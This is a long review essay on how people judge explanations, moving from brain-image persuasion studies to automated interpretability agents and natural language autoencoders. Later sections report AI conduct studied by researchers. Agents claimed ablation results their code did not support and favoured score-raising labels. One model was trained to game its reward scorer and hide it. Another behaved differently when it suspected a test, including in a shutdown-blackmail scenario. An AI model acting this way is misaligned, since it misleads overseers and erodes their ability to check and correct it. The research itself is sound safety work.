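The claim that brain images persuade people comes from three experiments in *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008). In the first, 156 students read short articles about invented brain studies whose conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. One article argued that watching television improves math skills because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Students were more likely to agree that the reasoning made sense when the article included a brain image than when it had a bar graph or no picture.

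The comparison with the bar graph was not quite fair. The graph showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe, while the image showed similar patches of activity in similar places. The image therefore offers more support for an argument that two tasks use the same part of the brain.

A second experiment, with 128 students, compared brain images with colorful maps of brain activity that were harder to recognize as brains. The result again favored the brain images, but it was significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test (t = 1.85). In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies. Those who saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion, by 0.26 points on a 4-point scale.

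McCabe and Castel described these effects as small to medium, but other writers were less careful. Michael and colleagues quote an education journal that said brain images make educators and scientists more likely to believe what they read, although the experiments had tested only undergraduates. By 2013 McCabe and Castel's paper had more than 200 citations, according to *Look Again* (Hook and Farah, 2013), yet hardly anyone had published a replication.

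Michael and colleagues wanted to build on the effect but had trouble reproducing it. They then ran the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten more times with a total of 1,971 people. The results ranged from −0.06 to 0.32 points. The largest increase came from a sample of only 68 people, while the largest sample, 529 students, showed an increase of 0.04. Combining these results with the original data gave an estimate of 0.07 points, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

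The size of the original experiment helps explain the difference. With about 54 people in each group and ratings as varied as theirs, a gap between groups had to reach roughly 0.25 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 0.07, an experiment of that size would usually have missed it, and any significant result in the expected direction would have been more than three times the true effect.

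Hook and Farah also found no effect of brain scans on credibility, in three experiments with 988 people. In the first, brain scans made short research descriptions seem more interesting, with an average rating of 78 out of 100, compared with 70 for photographs or bar charts. The two larger experiments, which used longer news articles, didn't find this difference in interest. In the last one, with 614 people, average agreement with the articles' conclusions on a 5-point scale was 3.72 with brain scans, 3.74 with photographs and 3.67 with bar charts.

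So researchers had accepted a striking claim about the persuasive power of brain images before anyone had tested it thoroughly. In *Critiquing a Classic*, a response to the wording study, the blogger Neuroskeptic had warned about a similar problem, the appeal of findings that confirm what people already believe.

### Mock jurors

Brain scans could do more harm in court than in a magazine. According to *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (2019), studies of ordinary readers largely prompted the research on jurors. Results from the juror studies are divided, partly because the early experiments combined images with testimony.

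Hook and Farah review several studies of how neuroscience evidence affects legal judgments. Gurley and Marcus (2008) studied insanity verdicts, but they always presented brain images with written testimony, so the testimony could have been what influenced people. McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011) found that mock jurors were more likely to convict when the evidence included an fMRI lie detection test. They described the test without showing any images, and the effect disappeared when a cross-examination criticized the method. Schweitzer and colleagues separated images from testimony in two 2011 studies and found that neuroscience testimony influenced jurors but images had no additional effect.

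Saks and colleagues (2014) found that images swayed mock jurors' decisions about the death penalty toward the side that presented them. Images may therefore matter in some trials, but the evidence for an effect of expert testimony is stronger.

### Why the results differ

In most of the image studies, the article already discussed the brain. Michael and colleagues suggest that the wording may have persuaded readers before they looked at the picture. The first experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues fits this idea, since the neuroscience sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points and the image added only 0.05. The experiment doesn't show what an image would do without the sentence. Im and colleagues (2017) found that articles about education received higher ratings with neuroscience text and images together than with either alone. But the articles with more neuroscience were also longer and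 had more pictures, as the British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, points out.

The order in which people see the material can matter too. When Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013) showed the same people a text with and without a brain image, the image raised ratings by half a standard deviation if it came second but made no difference if it came first. People who have just seen the plain version may take the image as an improvement, or guess what the experiment is about. Outside a laboratory, people rarely see the same article both with and without an image. The effect of neuroscience language doesn't depend on such comparisons, because Weisberg and colleagues found it even though each novice saw only explanations with neuroscience or only explanations without it.

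The studies also asked people different questions. Bennett and McLaughlin found stronger effects when people rated how satisfying an explanation was or how well they understood it than when they rated how convincing it was or gave a verdict. They hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs confirmation, but it makes sense because an irrelevant detail can make people feel they understand something without changing what they believe or decide.

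People's existing opinions can strongly affect how they judge neuroscience on controversial subjects. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave about 150 Americans a newspaper article on an invented brain study of the death penalty. Some read that the study showed executions deter crime, and others read that it showed they don't. Both supporters and opponents of the death penalty thought more highly of the neuroscience when it supported their view. A second experiment, about abortion, had the same result. Because every article described a brain study, these experiments can't show whether neuroscience was more persuasive than other evidence would have been.

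A larger study, *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* (Racine, Sattler and Escande, 2017), tested whether text and images about the brain made 2,378 Germans attribute less free will to people with an addiction. It found a modest effect on one of two measures, for cocaine but not for alcohol. Respondents' characteristics, such as education, made more difference than the text or images.

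General reasoning ability seems to offer little protection against the persuasive effect of neuroscience language. In three of four experiments, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that students who did better on logic problems were also better at telling good explanations from circular ones. But they were about as susceptible to the neuroscience as other students. Knowledge of the specific field appears to help more, but scientists from other fields still show the effect.

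### What carries over to interpretability

Interpretability figures differ enough from these materials that any lesson for them is an extrapolation. The best-supported lesson concerns the words around a figure. Suppose a company reports that its chatbot declined a request because its "refusal" feature was active. If researchers chose that label because the feature is active when the chatbot refuses, the sentence repeats the observation and adds a location, as the frontal lobe sentence did. It would explain more if the researchers could say what in the request activates the feature, or show that suppressing the feature stops the refusals. If people respond to the parts of a network as they do to the parts of a brain, the wording studies suggest that many readers would be satisfied without either.

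The weak effect of brain images may not carry over to interpretability visualizations. The images in these experiments mostly repeated what the text said, whereas a saliency map or a row of top-activating photographs is often the evidence itself. Michael and colleagues speculate that a brain scan may mean no more than an ink blot to people who don't know what the frontal lobes do. They note that pictures people can connect to something familiar make material easier to understand, and that people tend to take this ease as a sign of truth. A computed image of a cat's face is familiar, so it could well be more persuasive than a brain scan.

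Most participants in these experiments were students or paid online volunteers who quickly rated a short text. Interpretability researchers know their field, can read the methods and can often rerun the code, so irrelevant detail should impress them less. Regulators, journalists and engineers from other areas are probably closer to the participants. But some experts in Väth and colleagues' study gave high ratings to explanations that only restated the finding, which is a warning to specialists as well.

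These experiments also did not test the effect of selecting examples, which caused much of the trouble in the interpretability cases. They tested whether irrelevant material sways people, but the questions about songs that activated neuron 221 in BERT were relevant evidence. Even a careful reader who was not swayed by vivid examples would have had good reason to think that the neuron detects songs. That reader would have needed to see sentences from other sources to avoid the mistake.

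## Explanations produced by automated interpretability agents

An AI agent with access to BERT could check what else activates neuron 221, which someone reading a printed list of questions about songs can't do. An automated interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on another network. It proposes what a component does, chooses an experiment, reads the result, revises its hypothesis and eventually writes a conclusion. Researchers chose the texts GPT-4 saw when it labeled GPT-2's neurons, but an agent that chooses its own experiments also chooses which evidence to collect and report.

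### MAIA's experiments on image networks

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, introduced an early agent called MAIA. It used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could process images, to write short programs with these tools:

- find the 15 ImageNet photographs that most activate a neuron
- generate new images from a description
- edit an image, for example by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt
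- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which hasn't seen the earlier experiments, to describe images
- save results for later experiments.

If removing only the bow tie from a picture lowers a neuron's activation, that is better evidence for the label "bow tie" than the photographs that suggested the label.

To test MAIA, the researchers built 85 artificial neurons from an object detector, so they knew the right labels. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the right label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched better. They preferred MAIA's description 73% of the time when the other came from an older system that only looks at top-activating images, and 53% of the time when it came from a human expert who had used MAIA's tools. Because the judges only compared descriptions,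 these percentages don't measure how close MAIA's descriptions were to the right labels.

A more practical test used a network trained on pictures in which each breed of dog tended to appear against a particular background. MAIA examined 50 of the network's neurons and selected 22 that it labeled as responding to a breed regardless of the background. A classifier that used only those 22 correctly classified 83.7% of pictures with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 70.5% for random sets of 22 neurons. This result supports MAIA's labels, because MAIA had not used those pictures.

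MAIA also drew conclusions too early. When an image it had generated activated a neuron more than any of the photographs, it sometimes stopped experimenting and wrote a label that fitted only that image. In one case, it based a far too specific description on a single underwater scene. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that people need to supervise MAIA to catch this kind of confirmation bias.

Researchers continue to build on MAIA. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends its tools, and *AnyBottle* (2026) labels visual concepts with a similar agent that is instructed to conclude after 25 rounds.

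### Small networks with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer agent, HYVE, on 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow short programs. The programs specify what each of the 163 components does. For example, one network reports what fraction of the letters so far are "x", so for "c, x, a" it gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. One of its components marks every "x", and a later attention head averages the marks.

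HYVE observes a component, generates a hypothesis and tests it by intervening in the network. It tries up to three hypotheses per component. If none passes, it keeps the last as a tentative explanation.

The researchers ran HYVE with four language models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HYVE correctly assigned 79% of the components to one of five general roles, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it correctly described the task of 83% of the networks. Its descriptions of individual components were less accurate, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1.

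Testing was the weakest stage. On a sample of 17 components, the three strongest models nearly always formed hypotheses that followed from their observations, but many of the tests they planned did not check the whole hypothesis. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but its code ran without errors only 52% of the time.

When Khan and colleagues removed HYVE's testing stage, the share of networks whose task it described correctly fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. They also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HYVE did, but it intervened in only 15 of the networks. For 12 others it relied on observation, and for the remaining four it worked out the task from sample inputs and outputs without loading the network.

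HYVE's results were different on a circuit with ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the components correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions for the small networks, explained only one. Its errors often came from mistaking a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. This is only one circuit, but the result suggests that good performance on small artificial networks may not carry over to real ones.

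*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tested ten agent setups on 20 tasks, also found that causal work was harder for agents. They came close to an expert baseline at distinguishing concepts by their activations but were well behind it at steering.

### Agents that match published circuits

Circuits in real language models have no verified explanations to check an agent's answers against, so researchers often check whether the agent reaches the same conclusions as published work. Haklay and colleagues did this with six circuits, including the one GPT-2 uses to choose between "Mary" and "John". Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and had to explain each one. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, 6,382 in total. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions.

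The agent looked competitive with the human experts. But a baseline in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in a single pass did about as well as the agent. Letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently improve the score.

In one run, the agent was studying head 9.9, one of the name mover heads, and saw that the head gave "Joseph" 0.81 of its attention when Gregory was handing something over. The agent proposed five hypotheses, then planned tests with other verbs, the names in reverse order and a third person. The score does not count these steps, so the single-pass baseline, which could do none of them, could still get full marks for the same answer.

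The agent concluded that the head identifies the person who isn't acting. It added that this specialization "makes evolutionary sense", a claim none of its experiments had tested. It also attributed the choice of recipient to this head alone, although Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the wrong name.

Claude might not have needed experiments. When the researchers asked it about the circuit, it listed the groups of heads and their roles, with mostly correct head numbers. It had not mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, so researchers who hadn't asked directly could easily have missed that it could already describe the circuit.

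Informed guessing is harder to detect. Another of the six circuits tracks which object is in which box. Claude said it didn't recognize that circuit, but guessed a series of steps broadly like the published ones. Much of this can be inferred from the task itself, since to name the object in Box Z, a model must somehow find the earlier mention of the box and retrieve the object.

To find out whether the agent used its results on the name task, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with scrambled versions:

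result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Performance changed little at lower values of α but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. If Claude had relied on memory alone, even complete scrambling should have made no difference, so the experiments did matter.

The small change at lower values of α is harder to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a head gives the right name 0.8 of its attention on every prompt. With α = 0.6, the agent would see about 0.32 on the right name and 0.48 on some random word. The random word would differ from prompt to prompt, so the agent could still find the pattern by comparing prompts. The agent could also have remembered the answer.

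A match with a published explanation therefore can't show whether the agent remembered it, guessed it from the task or discovered it by experiment. The published explanation may also be incomplete, as with the previous-token head in Pythia-160M. In the box-tracking circuit, researchers had labeled 40 heads as fetching the correct object. When Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 examples, 28 gave the correct object the most attention in fewer than half of the examples. An agent that reported this accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the published explanation.

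To guard against memorization, Khan and colleagues left the name task out of their benchmark and chose a Llama circuit published after the stated training cutoffs of the models they tested on it.

### A manual review of 50 labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project for the fall 2025 cohort of the research program SPAR, reviewed labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for labeling autoencoder features from texts that activate them. The researchers took the first 50 features of an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B, and 19 of the labels (38%) failed their review:

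- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature was better explained by what it makes the model write next.
- Three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word label that the reviewers replaced with 14 words.
- Two were wrong. One said "short substrings" when the feature responded to tokens ending in "u".

The 38% isn't a rate of false labels, because the researchers also required them to be short and readable.

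They then built an agent that could test hypotheses on new text, steer the model and score its own labels. On 27 features, they compared it with Delphi and with human experts who had also tested prompts and tried steering. The detection score measures how well another model can use a label to tell which sentences activate the feature. The token score does the same for individual tokens. The average combines these two scores with a third based on text similarity.

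| Source of the label | Detection | Tokens | Average of three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

The experts' labels scored much lower than those from either automated method. Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute this largely to the scorer, which handled detailed labels badly. Delphi labeled one feature "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. An expert wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", and scored 59%. A careful reader could apply the expert's label to any sentence that contains "so far", so the extra detail shouldn't have lowered the score that much.

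The experts had added such details because a feature's strongest activations were often misleadingly clean. The weaker activations, more than 98% of the total, looked different and were much noisier. A label meant to cover them needed qualifications, which made it harder for the scoring model to use.

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' labels better, but the experts wrote them to meet the project's own criteria. Testing how well people can predict weak activations from each set of labels would be more convincing. Parkhamchuk and Payne also see the results as weak evidence that many features have no clean one-sentence explanation.

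### How a search selects evidence

The agent in this study could see its scores while it worked. For one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then rewrote its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement without investigating further. In other runs, it found the right explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. It rarely used steering because steering results didn't raise the score, though steering could have helped with the seven labels that missed a feature's effect on the output. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

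As with the thousand worthless labels, the best score in a large search is partly luck. Suppose an agent tests 45 labels on 20 texts each, and every label has a true accuracy of 80%. If the labels succeed or fail independently, there is a 96% chance that at least one gets 19 or more texts right. Labels that reword the same idea would tend to fail on the same texts, so in practice luck would inflate the best score less.

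Comparisons between first and revised labels have the same problem. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an agent revise a feature's first label up to four times, then ranked all the versions on seven measures. A revised label came first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet and 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They present this as a consistent improvement. But if five equally good labels were ranked at random, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time. For Claude's 60 features, we would expect 48 wins by chance, and the study found 50. With GPT-4o mini, the revisions won only 64% of the time, so the first label did better than a typical revision. To show an improvement, the researchers would need to compare the first label with a single revision, chosen in advance, on new text.

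A human author who tries several captions and publishes the clearest case selects evidence in the same way, and both the author and the agent can do so without any intent to deceive. The agent can do this on a much larger scale. Human experts using MAIA's tools took a median of seven steps per neuron. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, cheap enough to run on thousands of features. If its scorer favors short, simple labels, that bias will affect the explanations of all those features.

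An agent's discarded attempts are easier to recover than a person's, though. Software can save every query and result automatically, while people rarely write down the ideas they drop. Parkhamchuk and Payne could count the 45 rewrites because they had a record of the run. But the agent shouldn't decide what goes into that record. MAIA chose which results to save, and its later experiments couldn't use the ones it left out. An agent's summary can't replace the full record either. According to the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, agents have claimed ablation studies that their code didn't support. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers.

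### Tests that people skip

Agents can also reduce the problem of selection, because they can easily run tests that might prove a label wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent studied a feature that seemed to respond to the word "video". It wrote sentences about music videos, and the results showed that the feature responded to recorded evidence, not to videos in general. The agent could also write pairs of sentences that differed only in the supposed trigger, and unusual cases designed to disprove its current hypothesis. It found that another feature, which Delphi had attributed to the word "on", responded to nouns related to television.

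Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent writes 12 inputs that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. One feature was first labeled as knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent's tests showed that its main pattern was informal French. Another feature had two possible explanations, code and equations or medical research, and the agent reported that the feature probably had more than one meaning instead of choosing a single label.

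Automated agents can write 24 test sentences for each of several thousand features, which few people would do. But *SAEScientist-Bench* found that successful agents stood out for testing their hypotheses rigorously, designing informative counterexamples and interpreting the results correctly, not for how much they explored.

An agent can only write counterexamples for the alternatives it considers. If it suspected that neuron 221 detects songs, it might test the neuron on questions about recipes and visas, find that it doesn't activate, and become more confident. It would have little reason to try a passage from a novel in which someone takes something out of a briefcase.

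## Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English

Agents such as MAIA and HYVE run experiments before they write an explanation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead turns an activation directly into a few paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The descriptions read like reports of what a model was thinking, although the training doesn't check whether they are true.

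### How an NLA learns to describe activations

A sparse autoencoder compresses an activation into a few active features, while an NLA compresses it into text. The NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation at a point in its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, then:

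- description: z = verbalizer(h)
- rebuilt activation: ĥ = reconstructor(z)
- loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²
- variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²), where h̄ is the average activation

The NLAs for three Claude models explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in activations, on a scale where always outputting the average activation scores 0 and rebuilding every activation exactly scores 1.

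Unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on guesses written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be thinking at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. In the main stage of training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and learns to favor those that lead to the best reconstructions. A penalty keeps its writing close to its initial style.

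The loss doesn't measure whether the description is true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "baking" for every activation from a text about chemistry, and the reconstructor learned to turn "baking" into a chemistry activation. The reconstruction could be excellent even though every description was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the text doesn't even have to be readable, and some early runs without the warm start produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved.

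The researchers tested whether the published NLAs had developed a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries the information, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a false description also keeps its meaning when paraphrased or translated.

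### The rhyme and the Russian replies

The researchers checked their case studies with other methods. They began with the line about the carrot, which had led Claude 3.5 Haiku to plan a rhyme on "rabbit", and gave it to Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the line, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then used both versions to steer the model:

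- Δ = reconstructor(edited description) − reconstructor(original description)
- new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, Opus stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended with a comment on its own humor.

The result shows that the description is connected to something that affects the output. But a vector made by adding the word "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered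 with the difference, and odd answers became much more common. Because the edit changed only the reward, not the requested answer, this is better evidence that the descriptions capture something earlier in the process. However, the setup was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The Russian replies are probably the most convincing case. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before it began and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

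This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Retraining the model without them would better test whether they caused the behavior, but the NLA's output had led them to a specific hypothesis that could have been wrong.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

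Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they suspect it. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could suspect this without writing it. In one simulated scenario, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It declined, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

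For each transcript, the researchers took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to testing in at least one. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed suspicion in its output. Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. Steering the model toward or away from awareness of testing moved the measure in the expected direction. More realistic prompts gave equal or lower scores on all 11 evaluations tested, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

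The percentages mean little on their own, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each of a transcript's 50 descriptions had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms alone would make about 40% of transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) count as showing awareness. The low rate in coding sessions suggests that false alarms were much rarer than 1%. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less than the model openly expressed.

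Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the three checks don't establish a belief, because activations that represented an artificial-looking prompt or the format of a benchmark would change in the same way. This is a fair objection to the word "belief", but a signal that separates tests from ordinary use could still be useful to an auditor.

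### How often the descriptions are false

In the rhyme example, the NLA's description wrongly attributed the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" to the earlier text. To measure such confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split descriptions of ordinary text into claims and check them against the text. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Many of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

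Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to read NLA descriptions for their themes, and to trust a specific claim more if it recurs at several tokens, since true claims recur more often than false ones. This is sensible, but about a third of the claims about themes were also wrong. The researchers could check only claims about the text. Auditors are interested in claims about the model's reasoning, and nobody knows how often those are false.

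Zhang and Turner tested how much accurate reconstruction depends on true descriptions. They warm-started one NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and another on guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. The normal NLA explained 0.70 of the variance and the second explained 0.68, yet 99.3% of the second's claims were implausible. Few of the normal NLA's claims were plausible either, and the share fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main stage of training.

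One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie, and that word is the part of a description that matters most for rebuilding the activation. Training did remove useless material. When Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start guess with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. They used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so their figures can't be applied to Claude, but the experiments show that an NLA can reconstruct activations well while almost everything it writes is false.

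*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the source text. However, a different model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, both usefulness and confabulation increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in Claude's NLAs.

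Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal, called Flow-NLA. In an invented example, an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, so the description doesn't help a reconstructor that has to make a single guess. Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If that copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to work out that the activation points right, and the verbalizer is rewarded for the description.

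| Model | Released NLA | Retrained in the usual way | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support. Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the others, but most of their claims were still contradicted or unsupported. An automated judge produced these figures, and it could mark a claim as unsupported even if the claim correctly described the model's own processing.

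A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added such a reward for the last 50 training steps, and the share of accurate claims about the text rose substantially. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false. They also found that some abilities, such as revealing the method behind a math answer, declined with long training even as reconstruction kept improving.

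### Recognizing an activation without describing it correctly

A description can get a high reconstruction score by picking out the right activation, even if some of its details are wrong. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested this on one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He gave the reconstructor several competing accounts of an activation and recorded which one produced the closest match. Choosing an account this way should be easier than a human monitor's task, because the score uses the real activation, which the monitor never sees.

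The true account beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, eight for each of 40 conversations. Denamganaï then made rival accounts with one false claim each, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright" in an account of a conversation about trademark compliance. The true account beat these rivals 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 35 conversations the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the reconstructor may have been unable to tell them apart.

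The size of the changes helps explain this. A single false claim increased the reconstruction error, which is the angle between the rebuilt and real activations, by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to harmless rewording than to a false statement.

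A serious weakness of the experiment is that it treats the NLA's own description as the true account. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims from the released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted, so many of the "true" accounts probably contained false claims already. Comparing an account that has several errors with one that has an extra error is less informative than comparing a true account with a false one. The finding that one changed claim hardly affects the score doesn't depend on the original description being true.

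In a related argument, Šekrst and Geld imagine an NLA that describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning the words may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the claim about the model's decision could be false or missing without affecting the score. By contrast, researchers had tested the Dallas diagram with an intervention whose result could have contradicted it.

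The rhyme and reward experiments show that researchers can apply the same kind of test to NLA descriptions, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge. But they worry that such tests may be unavailable where people most want to use NLAs, such as in looking for hidden goals or strategic deception. They propose that developers report what an activation responds to separately from what it supposedly does, and label its supposed effect a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervention.

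### Whether the descriptions help investigators

An explanation with many errors can still point an investigator in the right direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. One sign of this training was that it put chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to find the common cause of such habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, and agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time.

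That is a real gain on a hard task, although the agents still failed in most runs. The NLA didn't help them find significantly more of the odd habits, and it gave no benefit when they could search the text from the model's first stage of training, where the cause was easy to find. The result also depended on the choice of layer, since the common cause never appeared in the descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but makes it easier for an agent with an NLA to succeed.

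Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions evidently contained information that the model had but could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so someone with a stronger model might not need the NLA for such questions.

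A related tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. Researchers train oracles on activations for which they already know the answers, and investigators can then ask about exactly what interests them. But the question itself suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question, so the investigator's expectations have less opportunity to influence its description.

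In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether such tools help explain ordinary behavior. Their system, CHIVE, searches a model's answers for something unexpected, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When an agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, which suggests that the original names had misled the model.

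The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 agents a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. An edit counted as effective if it changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by at most 15. Some agents had only the transcript and the edit, while others could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

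None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for agents based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it persisted after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The agents did use the tools' output. In the random-number case, the NLA's mention of "min and max" helped, but in other cases the tools' output left out the cause or misled the agent. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, which the agent could already see in the transcript. They explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that worked.

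### What CHIVE implies for system cards

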